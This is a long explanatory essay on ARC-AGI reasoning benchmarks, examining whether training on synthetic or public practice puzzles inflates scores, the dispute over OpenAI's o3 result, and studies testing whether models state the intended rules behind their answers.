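Every synthetic input also has a strip of ten cells at its border that assigns a role to each colour, such as "background" or "object". Once a model has learned to read this strip, it can do so in every synthetic task. In ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, a colour key can take a new form in every task, and the solver has to recognise it as a key.

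Therefore, 12,000 different rules could well cover almost none of the hidden tasks. Generating more tasks is easier than covering the hidden ones. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a separate contest system, reports generating more than 2.3 million synthetic tasks for a small language model. Some of them use cellular automata, in which a cell changes according to the state of its neighbours. Those tasks add coverage only if the benchmark's designers came up with similar rules.

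In another experiment, Nguyen and Trinh found that training on generated tasks helped the NVARC model solve new tasks from the same programs, but not real evaluation tasks. They trained it on 36,000 tasks from 72 short programs, chosen so that every grid size from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 appeared. On new tasks from those programs, the number it solved rose from 14 to 148 out of 240. On real evaluation tasks, the number of test inputs it solved fell from nine to eight out of 47.

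By the formula, if the 72 programs had covered 10% of the hidden tasks, a 56-point improvement on those tasks would have added roughly 5.6 points to the hidden score. But the score was about two points lower than the released model's. Unless the training greatly lowered the score on other tasks, the programs covered very few of the hidden tasks.

The 2.8-point gain from the real tasks is also ambiguous. It is larger than chance would usually produce, and a run with the otherwise unchanged software gave almost the same result. But the same people chose both the real tasks and the hidden ones. Further practice on the public tasks may have taught the model to infer rules better, or just more about the kind of rule those people like, since human-made practice tasks can inflate a score as generated ones can.

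### Synthetic tasks for a reasoning model

NVARC outputs its answer without writing out any reasoning first. Nguyen and Trinh also experimented with Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model with 27 billion weights that usually writes tens of thousands of tokens before it answers.

The model was first trained to give the answer immediately, using 37,201 examples, about 97% of them synthetic. It then scored 2.08% on the semi-private tasks. Before this training, it scored 1.5% when answering without working, so the training added only about 0.6 percentage points.

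They then trained the model on its own working. It attempted the public tasks, and a program kept the 1,036 attempts that ended in the right grid and passed some quality checks. Adding material from synthetic tasks didn't help. With a limit of 32,000 tokens of working, the model trained on its own successful attempts solved 51 of the 172 public test inputs, while the version with 1,584 explanations of synthetic tasks solved 43.

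Another version was trained on 1,000 synthetic tasks, with an explanation of each task in place of the working. This model solved nine inputs, compared with 37 for the model trained only on its own attempts, though the test conditions differed slightly. It began 149 of its 172 attempts with "Solution summary", and none of those attempts was right. It had apparently learned to state a rule before looking for one, because whoever writes an explanation already knows the answer. The form of the training text probably lowered the score more than the rules in it did, so this result is weak evidence against synthetic tasks themselves.

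Training the model on its own attempts also made little difference to its accuracy. With a limit of 64,000 tokens and one attempt per input, the trained version solved 63 inputs and the original solved 57, a difference well within normal variation. Nguyen and Trinh still raised this model's semi-private score from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly through how they used the 12 hours of computing time. For example, they gave every test input one long attempt before starting any second attempts, and they had the model write its rule as a program that a computer could check on the demonstration pairs.

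In the study, the schedule and the program check affected the score far more than any change in training data did. A reader who saw only the two scores might well have credited the training. Comparisons between contest entries in general could mislead in the same way.

### How far do systems get without generated rules?

Several small systems were never trained on generated tasks, so such training can't have inflated their scores. Some of them do surprisingly well on ARC-AGI-1.

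| System | What it learned from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Only the task it is solving | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | ARC tasks | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's transformer | Public training and evaluation tasks, without the test answers | 44% | 7% |

CompressARC, which has only 76,000 weights, is the clearest case. Its coverage is zero, so its 20% score comes entirely from solving tasks with unfamiliar rules. Another system with a much higher score may have a lower success rate on such tasks, although there is no particular reason to assume so.

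The Tiny Recursive Model won first prize for the best paper in 2025. It builds on an earlier design, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, and has seven million weights, several hundred times fewer than NVARC. It makes up for its small size by revising its answer repeatedly, so it can correct early mistakes. The network starts with a provisional output grid and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the grid, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times.

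*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes Mithil Vakde's model, a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It trains from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It trains on all the tasks together, including the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks, and each task has its own set of numbers in which the network can store what is special about that task's rule. An earlier version, described in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, scored 27.5%.

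Unlike CompressARC, both this model and the Tiny Recursive Model learn from other ARC tasks, so neither has zero coverage. Vakde writes that the training set contains every concept needed in the evaluation set. The two models' scores show how far a system can get with human-made practice tasks and without generated rules, but some of the evaluation tasks may still have resembled the practice tasks.

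Hu and colleagues' image network is an intermediate case, because it trained on RE-ARC, which provided more examples but no new rules. It scored 54.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, only about two points below BARC's combined system, which had trained on hundreds of thousands of tasks with new rules. Evidently a system doesn't need many generated rules to score this well on ARC-AGI-1.

Subtracting one system's score from another's doesn't show the effect of generated data, because almost any answer is possible depending on the pair. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a network with 150 million weights that trained on RE-ARC, ARC-GEN and one of BARC's collections of generated tasks, among other sources. It solved 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, 14.5 percentage points less than Vakde's model did without generated rules. That difference probably has little to do with generated tasks,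 since the network was built to use little compute and takes less than a second of computing time per task, while Vakde's model trains on the evaluation tasks' own demonstrations for an hour and a half.

On ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, the comparison favors training on generated tasks. The three systems in the table score between 4% and 8%, while NVARC scores 24% to 29% on hidden tasks. Generated tasks may help much more when rules have several interacting parts, because the public tasks contain only a few examples of each combination. But NVARC is also a far larger network that began as a general language model, which could explain much of its lead.

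A program without a neural network does better than these three. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) presents AlexNot, which searches for the program that describes a task's grids most compactly. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks in about 30 seconds of CPU time per task. AlexNot needs no practice tasks, but its makers supplied hand-written pattern detectors, which count as prior knowledge.

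Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. They take this as evidence that the two approaches work better together. That may be true, but Nguyen and Trinh's four runs of NVARC alone averaged 28.96%, and a lucky run could account for the 2.6-point difference.

### The 2026 contest

The December 2026 scores are much higher than any of these. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and three other teams passed 85%. Faisal attributes the year's progress in general terms to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but doesn't say what any of the four teams trained on.

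The results don't settle how much generated tasks matter, because high coverage and a high success rate on unfamiliar rules produce the same score. A score above 90% on hidden tasks is therefore not proof of real ability. The results also don't show that the winners made more synthetic tasks than NVARC had, even though that approach had worked the year before.

Faisal also mentions a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. This is more than four times the Tiny Recursive Model's score. "From scratch" only means that the network started with random weights instead of a language model's, so its makers could still have trained it on millions of generated tasks.

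ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* requires prize winners to publish their code and methods, so other researchers can see what the winning systems trained on. If a system used generated tasks, they can retrain it without them and measure how much its score changes. A better experiment would remove only the generated tasks that resemble a chosen group of test tasks. If the score fell sharply on that group and stayed the same on the others, the system probably succeeded originally because it had trained on tasks similar to those in the test.

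Nguyen and Trinh's other experiments show that a system can score well above NVARC on the contest's hardware without using any synthetic tasks made by entrants. The version of Qwen3.8-27B that scored 44.03% was trained further only on its own solutions to public tasks. Their best result, 56.67%, came from a larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which they didn't train further.

That model was hard to fit into memory. It has 125 billion weights, most of them in small sub-networks called experts, and uses only a few experts for each token. Nguyen and Trinh removed the experts that seemed least useful, judging this partly by which ones the model used on ARC training tasks. This freed enough memory for the model to work on more tasks at once. They also gave it a tool for checking its programs.

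Better open reasoning models, as well as generated puzzles, thus helped raise scores from 24% to well over 50% on this kind of hardware. The scores may still be inflated, because Nguyen and Trinh controlled only what the models learned after their release, and Qwen's developers may already have trained them on similar puzzles.

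## Did leading AI models learn from similar tasks, and would that discredit their scores?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish their models' training data, so outsiders can't check whether those models were trained on puzzles like the ones in ARC-AGI. OpenAI has disclosed some of this information for one model, o3.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o3

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the December 2024 scores of a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1. The model was tested in two settings, which differed in how many attempts it made at each task before submitting an answer.

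| Attempts per task | Semi-private tasks (100) | Public evaluation tasks (400) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 82.8% |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 91.5% |

GPT-4o, a plain language model that OpenAI had released earlier that year, had scored 5%. (ARC Prize has since recalculated the cost of the o3 test with a later price list. It now gives $26 and $4,560 per task, far below the earlier estimates.)

According to a note under the results, OpenAI had trained this model on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 tasks. OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

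An OpenAI staff member played down o3's training on ARC tasks, writing that they made up a tiny fraction of its training data and that the company had not trained the final model further for the benchmark. Chollet wrote that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had not generated synthetic ARC tasks either.

These statements don't specify how OpenAI used the 300 tasks to train the model. OpenAI may have trained it on the tasks and their answers as ordinary text. Or it may have had the model attempt each task many times and reinforced whatever steps led to the right grid. The second method could teach a model much more about how to approach such puzzles, even if the tasks were a tiny fraction of the training data.

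The lower scores on the semi-private tasks are weak evidence of overfitting. The public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 were already easier, and OpenAI's disclosure was about the training tasks, a separate set. There are also only 100 semi-private tasks, so the seven-point gap at the lower setting is only one and a half times its standard error.

### Why the released o3 scored lower

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting and 53% at medium. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored no more than about 3%. OpenAI said it had not directly trained this version on ARC-AGI.

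It is tempting to conclude that the 300 tasks had been worth more than 20 points. But ARC Prize lists four other differences between the two versions:

- The released o3 was a different model.
- It could take images as well as text.
- OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products.
- It had less computing power available for each answer.

The last of these could account for much of the gap. Going from six attempts to 1,024 raised the preview's score by 12 points, as did going from low to medium for the released model. The released model also returned no answer for seven of the 100 tasks at medium, and ARC Prize marked those as wrong.

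Results from the high setting might have helped, but the model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks before it failed or ran out of time, and it got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this result off the leaderboard because the tasks the model finished first were easier than the rest.

So the effect of the 300 tasks could be from almost nothing to more than 20 points. Still, the comparison suggests that most of o3's improvement over earlier models didn't depend on deliberate training on the benchmark. GPT-4o scored 5% and the released o3 scored 53%, a rise about two-thirds as large as the one from GPT-4o to the preview's 75.7%. ARC Prize considers it likely that the released model had some indirect exposure to the public tasks, since they are all over the internet, but GPT-4o probably did too.

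### The Foundation's claim about later models

A year later, in *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet and colleagues claimed more broadly that the leading reasoning models now overfit to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 without having seen any of the hidden tasks.

*ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation's paper of April 2026, adds a way in which this could happen on a very large scale. The developers repeat four steps:

1. A model writes new tasks in the style of the benchmark. For example, it might write one in which only the blocks inside a frame fall to the floor.
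2. The model tries to solve the new tasks and writes out its working.
3. A program checks the answers and discards the failed attempts.
4. The developers train the model on the working from the successful attempts, then start again with the improved model.

The loop works even if the model starts out bad at these puzzles. If it has a 5% chance of solving a task and makes 32 independent attempts, the probability that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Most tasks of this difficulty will therefore yield at least one successful attempt to train on. After the next round of training, the chance per attempt will be higher.

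A model trained like this learns lines of reasoning, such as "there is empty space under the blocks, so check whether they fall", and doesn't need to remember any particular grid. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the loop could produce millions of tasks and cover the benchmark so densely that a model would hardly have to work out anything new during the test.

The Foundation believes that c in the coverage formula has become large. A large number of tasks doesn't guarantee this. For example, the 12,000 rules generated by Nguyen and Trinh's program looked very little like those of ARC-AGI-2. A leading language model would probably imitate human puzzle authors better than their program did, since it was trained on so much human writing, but nobody outside the companies can check this.

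The Foundation also leaves open whether any company did this on purpose. A company could easily have done it without any interest in the benchmark. Developers train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and grid puzzles are another kind that is easy to produce. A developer who asked a model to write a million varied reasoning puzzles would probably get some that looked like ARC-AGI tasks.

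### Gemini 3 and the names of the colours

The Foundation's evidence for its claim is a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The Foundation's test software had given the model grids of whole numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The benchmark's own displays use green for 3 and magenta for 6.

Gemini had almost certainly learned the colours from ARC-AGI material. Randomly matching the right ten colour names to the ten digits would get both colours right only once in 90 times. The model also didn't use the usual numbering of text colours in computer terminals, where green is 2 and magenta is 5.

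But that material didn't necessarily include practice puzzles. Researchers and hobbyists have discussed ARC-AGI tasks online since 2019, often referring to the colours, and the code for displaying the grids is public. A model could have learned the colours from a few web pages.

The line adds little evidence of heavy practice. Suppose a model trained on millions of practice puzzles would name the colours correctly 90% of the time, and a model that had only seen descriptions of the benchmark would do so 60% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two histories equally likely should then raise the probability of heavy practice from 50% to 60%. These figures are guesses, but the rate for the model without practice can't be very low, because any model trained on most of the web will have seen a lot of text about ARC-AGI.

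Knowing the colours also doesn't help solve a task, since a rule that makes blocks fall works the same way whatever the colours are called. Recognising the benchmark may help a bit more, since it implies that one rule links all the pairs, that every cell must be right and that the rule probably involves objects, symmetry or counting. But the designers published the training tasks so that solvers could learn these things.

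The Foundation calls the line "one bit of evidence", and Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure precisely how much the overfitting helps. The colours add little to the case that leading models have practised on many similar puzzles. That claim is plausible mainly because such practice costs companies little and fits the way they already train reasoning models.

### Scores in November 2026

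The question matters more now because the best commercial models score near the maximum on both grid benchmarks. When ARC Prize announced its 2025 contest results, the best score it had verified for a commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 was 37.6%, by Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows a selection from ARC Prize's *Results*, which goes up to 20 November 2026.

| Model | Company | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
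| GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 96.5% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | DeepSeek | 94.5% | 78.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 94.5% | 60.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 89.0% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 87.5% | 42.4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | NVIDIA | 22.7% | 1.9% |

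Scores like these come from the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) specifies this for that model's ARC-AGI-2 score of 90.4%. The top three models scored well above the average participant in the Foundation's human study, who solved 66% of the test inputs in ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-1 no longer distinguishes between the best models. Ten entries on the full list, all from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, score exactly 98.5%. Perhaps they all fail the same one or two tasks, in which case those tasks may be flawed.

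The bottom row of the table is some evidence against the simplest overfitting explanation, that the leading models score well just because the benchmark's public material was in their training data. NVIDIA could download the same public tasks as everyone else, and its researchers had won the 2025 contest with a different model, yet Nemotron solved hardly any of ARC-AGI-2.

Models with similar scores on the grids can also score very differently on other tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and were about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2. On the games of ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scored 72.44% and Inkling 2.55%. One possible reason is that Inkling owes more of its grid scores to practice on grids. But the games also require exploration and long-term planning, and scores can depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's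 *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning between requests.

### Chollet's objection to practice

Before o3 existed, Chollet was already worried about models training on similar puzzles. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (June 2024), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a score of 80% by a large language model would mean that such models were on track to general intelligence. Chollet replied that it would depend on how the model had done it. A model trained on millions or billions of similar puzzles would be relying on overlap between those puzzles and the test, which he described as "still using memorization."

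He considered it legitimate to give a model a tool for running code or to teach it Core Knowledge. But he called it cheating to try to anticipate the test by generating so many tasks that some would inevitably match it. He thought Core Knowledge was too basic to require tens of millions of examples, so a developer who used that many was probably teaching the model something else.

He compared such a model with a five-year-old who had never seen an IQ test and knew only about things like counting, objects and symmetry. He said the child could solve more than half of the tasks and would beat the language models of the time. He gave no source, and the estimate seems optimistic, since adults in the *H-ARC* study averaged 64.2% on the public evaluation tasks even with three attempts. Still, Chollet's argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, because those adults had not practised on millions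 of puzzles either.

Patel questioned whether people come to such puzzles without practice. Children spend years on algebra drills before they are good at it. Average scores on Raven's matrices have risen over the generations, and he suggested this might be because children now see more patterns like these on screens. Even the idea of an object bouncing off a wall might come from arcade games such as Pong.

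Chollet counted bouncing as Core Knowledge. He also agreed that reasoning requires memory, because a solver needs building blocks to combine. He objected to a system retrieving a complete solution from memory, which leaves it nothing to combine.

Patel also asked why it should matter whether a model has seen similar tasks before, since a model trained on everything could do everything. Chollet answered that nobody can train a model on everything, because the world keeps changing. He said people need intelligence because they keep meeting situations that nothing prepared them for, while insects can get by with fixed programs for behaviour.

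### What does a model learn from generated puzzles?

Jack Cole's team, which held the best score at the time of that interview, had trained its model on millions of generated puzzles. Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater*, argue that this training did more than leak solutions into the model. They believe that it taught Core Knowledge along with some less obvious habits:

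- expecting each example to consist of an input and its output;
- preferring simple rules of the kind that people like;
- checking a possible rule against all the examples.

They argue that without these habits, a model would spend most of its effort during the test identifying the type of problem.

They also tried to keep their generated puzzles from encouraging memorisation. If a puzzle's demonstrations don't settle which way the blocks fall but the right answer is always "down", a model will learn to answer "down" without using the demonstrations. So the team put more information in the demonstrations than a solver would strictly need.

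Their results on the 100 private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 are some evidence of the practice's effect. "Voting" means the model solved several rotated and mirrored versions of each task and submitted the most common answers.

| Model | Practice | Model alone | With voting | With voting and test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | About 10% of the data | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Base | All the data | 5% | 13% | 39% |
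| Large | About 10% of the data | 10% | 18% | 26% |

The base model scored 5% without test-time training, and most of its final score came from training on each test task's demonstration pairs. If the practice puzzles had covered most of the test and the model could simply recall the solutions, it should have done well without this step. The large model, with a tenth of the practice, scored higher than the base model before test-time training but lower after it. Extra practice thus seems to have made the base model better at learning from a new task's examples, which is close to what the benchmark is meant to measure.

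These results call for caution, though, because the two models differed in size as well as practice, and the 13-point gap in the last column is only about twice the standard error for 100 tasks. A few steps of training on the demonstrations might also help a model find a rule it had already learned and adjust the details. In 2024, Chollet similarly described Cole's system as a bank of millions of small programs with very shallow recombination, but he praised its test-time training because it let the model adapt to each task.

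The same doubt applies to preferring rules that people like. This preference helps with any puzzle written by a person, and people have it without practising on ARC-AGI. Training on imitations of the benchmark's tasks teaches this general preference, but it also teaches a preference for the rules that this benchmark's authors like, which helps only on ARC-AGI. The score doesn't show how much each preference contributed.

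### Did o3 cheat?

The disclosure about o3 provoked a similar argument on the web forum LessWrong. *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(* argued that training on the public tasks had turned a test of general intelligence into another test of memorised rules. It suggested that most of o3's score probably came from that training, because OpenAI would otherwise have published a result without it.

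That last inference is weak, because if the 300 tasks were mixed into o3's general training, OpenAI may have had no otherwise identical model to test. Cost would not have been much of an obstacle at the lower setting, though, since ARC Prize later estimated that running all 100 semi-private tasks cost about $2,700.

Commenters objected that the organisers provide the public training set for training, so using it can't be cheating. One asked whether people lack general intelligence because they need to practise or be shown how to do most valuable tasks. Another pointed out that nobody had complained about the previous champion, which had trained only on ARC tasks. But this commenter still thought generating millions of examples was arguably cheating.

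The 2024 contest winners did more to prepare for ARC than OpenAI is known to have done with o3. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, an essay about the o3 result, lists enlarging the ARC training set among the winners' main strategies.

The post's author soon put "cheated" in quotation marks and made a better argument, that people were confusing two versions of the test. In the official contest, a developer prepares a system on the public tasks and then measures how it does on hidden ones. In the other version, a general-purpose model takes the test without preparation. Under the official rules, the best contest entries beat OpenAI's o1, the predecessor of o3, but nobody concluded that those small specialised systems were more intelligent than o1. Most people who compare chatbots by their ARC-AGI scores have the second version in mind, so they would want to know that o3 was prepared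 this way and the others were not.

This seems right, so o3's score was legitimate under the rules but not directly comparable with o1's. The same applies to the scores in the table of current models. A reader can take GPT-6.2's 95.8% as a measure of how well it solves tasks of this kind, but treating the score as a measure of how well the model handles unfamiliar problems requires an assumption about its training.

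### Where the two sides disagree

Part of the dispute is about facts that experiments could in principle establish. Chollet and his critics disagree about how much of a hidden set the practice puzzles cover, whether a model learns a general method from them, and how much relevant practice people get in childhood.

The remaining disagreement is about what the test is for. A model might train on ten million grid puzzles and then be able to solve any new one from three examples, whoever wrote it. Cole and Osman could call that a success because the model learns new rules during the test. By Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency, the ten million puzzles count against the model, and one would want to see how it learned something other than grid puzzles before calling it intelligent. More grid tests wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because both sides already agree on what the model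 can do.

Chollet accepts that solvers need some prior knowledge, and the commenters who defended o3 would probably not defend a system that knew the hidden rules in advance. Between those extremes, the number of puzzles a model practiced on matters less than how well it solves tasks unlike any of them.

### Experiments that would help

The simplest experiment is to recolour the tasks by swapping the digits that represent the colours, or replacing them with letters, and see whether the score falls. A fall would suggest that the model was relying on the tasks' familiar appearance. But a model might also find letters harder to read in general, so testers would also need to make the same change to some newly written tasks. If the model lost ten points on the old tasks and only two on the new ones, it had probably recognised some of the old ones.

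If the score stays the same, however, the model could still have practised on every rule in the test, because changing the colours doesn't change the rule. Some systems also practise with changed colours. Cole and Osman, for example, shuffle them at random during test-time training, so their model would probably keep its score whether or not it had learned the rules beforehand.

New tasks would be more informative. Patel mentioned a precedent in which the company Scale AI wrote new questions to match GSM8K, a well-known school mathematics benchmark. Some models, including ones from Mistral, did much worse on the new questions, while Claude and GPT did about as well as before.

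That experiment detects memorised questions, which ARC-AGI's hidden sets already do. Detecting practice on similar rules would require new tasks that differ in kind from the old ones. Chollet recommended this in the same interview, advising people to write private tasks that were obvious to humans but as original as possible. Ideally, the task writers would work from the list of Core Knowledge without having studied the existing tasks, and testers would check with human participants that the new set was as hard as the old one. Since ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation has addressed the problem by making its private tasks differ in kind from the public ones.

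Even then, outsiders would not know how a model had acquired its ability. To find out, a developer would have to train two copies of the model, one with ARC-like puzzles and one without, and test both on the old and the new tasks. The training data for the second copy would have to exclude generated puzzles as well as the benchmark's own files, because the generated puzzles are the main concern. The developer could probably save most of the cost by starting both copies from the same language model and repeating only the later reasoning training.

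The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| | Hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks | Equally hard tasks of new kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with ARC-like puzzles | 95% | 70% |
| Trained without them | 50% | 50% |

Here the practice added 45 points on the benchmark but only 20 on the new tasks. The other 25 points came from the practice puzzles' resemblance to the benchmark and inflate the score. The 20 points would be a real improvement at working out rules in grids. Patel could compare that improvement to what a student gains from algebra drills, and Chollet could still object to the number of puzzles it took.

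With 100 tasks in each set, the standard error of the 25-point gap in the top row would be about five points, so the experiment could easily detect inflation that large. Reliably detecting a five-point inflation would take at least several hundred tasks in each set.

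## Does a correct answer show that the intended rule was found?

At least three rules fit the falling task from the first section: the blocks fall to the floor, they move down two rows, or the grid turns upside down. A solver gets full credit with any of them, and the rules would give different answers only on other grids, such as taller ones or ones with a block in the middle row.

According to *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, nearly all of the 800 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks have only one test input. A solver can therefore get a task right with a rule that would fail on another input. Practice on similar tasks might make this more likely if it teaches a model shortcuts that often work on such puzzles.

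### Several tasks for each concept

One remedy is to test the same idea in several tasks. Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell did this in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022), using the program that came second in the 2020 contest. The program had solved a task in which all the objects move to a red boundary, but solved only 8% of their new variations on the idea of a boundary.

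With Arseny Moskvichev, they then built ConceptARC, which covers 16 concepts with ten tasks each. Every task has three test inputs, for 480 in total. Among the sameness tasks, one keeps only the objects with the same shape, another keeps the lines with the same orientation, and another compares the two halves of the grid. The tasks are deliberately easier than those of ARC-AGI-1. Everyone had three guesses per input.

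| Solver | Average over the 16 concepts | Worst and best concept |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 83% and 97% |
| Wind's program (first in 2020) | 51% | 23% and 77% |
| Second-placed program | 28% | 3% and 57% |
| GPT-4 | 19% | 3% and 33% |

(The human average leaves out 67 of the 482 participants, who had failed very simple tasks or given empty or nonsensical explanations.)

A high score on a whole group is better evidence than one correct answer, because a shortcut would have to work in ten different tasks. But the score still depends only on the output grids, and by 2025 reasoning models were producing correct grids about as often as people did.

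### Asking the models for their rules

Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues therefore required models to state their rule in plain language along with each output grid. Their study first appeared in October 2025 as "Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?" and is now called *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, giving the grids as either numbers or images and allowing one attempt at each test input.

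The team compared each rule with the one the task's author had in mind. They called a rule unintended if it fitted the demonstrations but differed from the author's rule, and incorrect if it didn't fit the demonstrations. These classifications take judgement. When four people classified the same 192 rules separately, pairs of them agreed 85% of the time on average.

The table gives the results for models that could also write and run Python code. The last column counts intended rules whether or not the grid was right. Its figures for text are calculated from the study's percentages.

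| Model and input | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule | Intended rule found |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 27% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 28% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 19% | 57% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 30% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 21% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 39% | 14.4% |

People got 73% of the grids right on their first attempt, and about 7% of their correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The 7% is a little low, because the rules for another 19% of the correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding those grids raises the share to 9%. If all the unclassified rules had been unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26%, almost the same as for o3, but that seems unlikely.

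Many of the unintended rules used the numbers that stand for colours. In a task about above and below, o3 identified the odd colour as the one with the largest number. This worked only because that happened to be true in both demonstrations.

In another task, shapes overlap and the solver has to find the one at the bottom. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. A covered shape has cells missing, so this rule often works, and it would have given the right answer for all the task's test inputs. It would fail if a sparse shape, such as a thin cross, lay on top of a solid square.

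Some tasks also had so few plausible outputs that a guess had a good chance of being correct. In one task about horizontal and vertical orientation, the answer had to be a cyan line either along the top or down the right-hand side. A solver that noticed this but didn't know how to choose would be right about half the time, even though scoring required an exact match.

The team found that the model's grid followed from its stated rule in over 90% of cases, but the model may still have arrived at the grid another way.

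### The right rule and the wrong grid

Scoring only the output grid can also give a solver too little credit. When the tasks were shown as images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, largely because they misread the size of the grid or the position of objects. Gemini found the rule four times as often as it produced the right grid.

In the text results, o3 scored 20 points higher than Claude on correct grids, but the two found the intended rule equally often. Claude had the right rule in 30% of its failures, compared with 9% for o3. Some of those failures were only formatting errors, and accepting grids in the wrong format would have raised Claude's score by about four points.

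The team did not classify the rules of newer models, but they ran a small experiment on GPT-5.2 in which they replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?", which have no natural order. The model's average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and from 23% to 15% on those of ARC-AGI-2. They take this as a sign that the model had overfitted to the digits. That may be right, but they did not run the control described in the previous section, which is to make the same change to newly written tasks.

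### Testing a rule on fresh examples

Reading thousands of rules by hand is slow. An example generator can replace much of this reading, because it supplies new inputs with known outputs for testing each rule. A wrong rule that gives the right output on 90% of a generator's examples would pass all of ten tests 35% of the time, and all of 50 tests only 0.5% of the time.

This works only if the two rules give different outputs on some of the examples. The earlier generator for the falling task would never produce such an example for "fall" and "move down two rows".

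*Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this kind. GPT-4o solved 83 of the 400 public training tasks at least once in five tries. The researchers then gave it 100 new inputs from RE-ARC for each of those 83 tasks. On 58% of the tasks, it got fewer than 10% of the new inputs right, and it reached 60% on only eight. In 35 of the 83 tasks, the method it described could not have produced the correct answer it gave. RE-ARC's examples often vary more than the originals, which makes the drop look worse than it is. One success in five tries may also have been luck.

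Reasoning models do better but are still inconsistent. Mondorf and colleagues gave each of their 1,600 new tasks ten test inputs. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the inputs. It solved at least one input in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%.

Failing one input in ten doesn't prove that a model has the wrong rule. A solver that knew every rule but slipped on one grid in ten, on average, would get all ten inputs right in only 35% of tasks. Testers can separate slips from wrong rules by asking for the rule as a program, which a computer then applies without copying errors.

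Beger, Ryan Yi and Mitchell did this in *PotARCin* (September 2026), along with four other tests. For each public training task of ARC-AGI-1, a model had to:

- write a program for the rule;
- judge whether five new pairs follow the rule;
- make up a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work out an input that would lead to a given output.

The five models tested were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. They produced the right grid on the ordinary test for 63% to 89% of the tasks, but passed all five of the new tests for only 21% to 58%. Some of that gap arises because passing five tests is harder than passing one. A model that passed each test 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five 59% of the time.

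The models' ranking also changed, which is harder to explain by arithmetic. MiniMax scored 73% on ordinary grids and Kimi 63%, but Kimi passed all five tests on 39% of the tasks and MiniMax on 21%.

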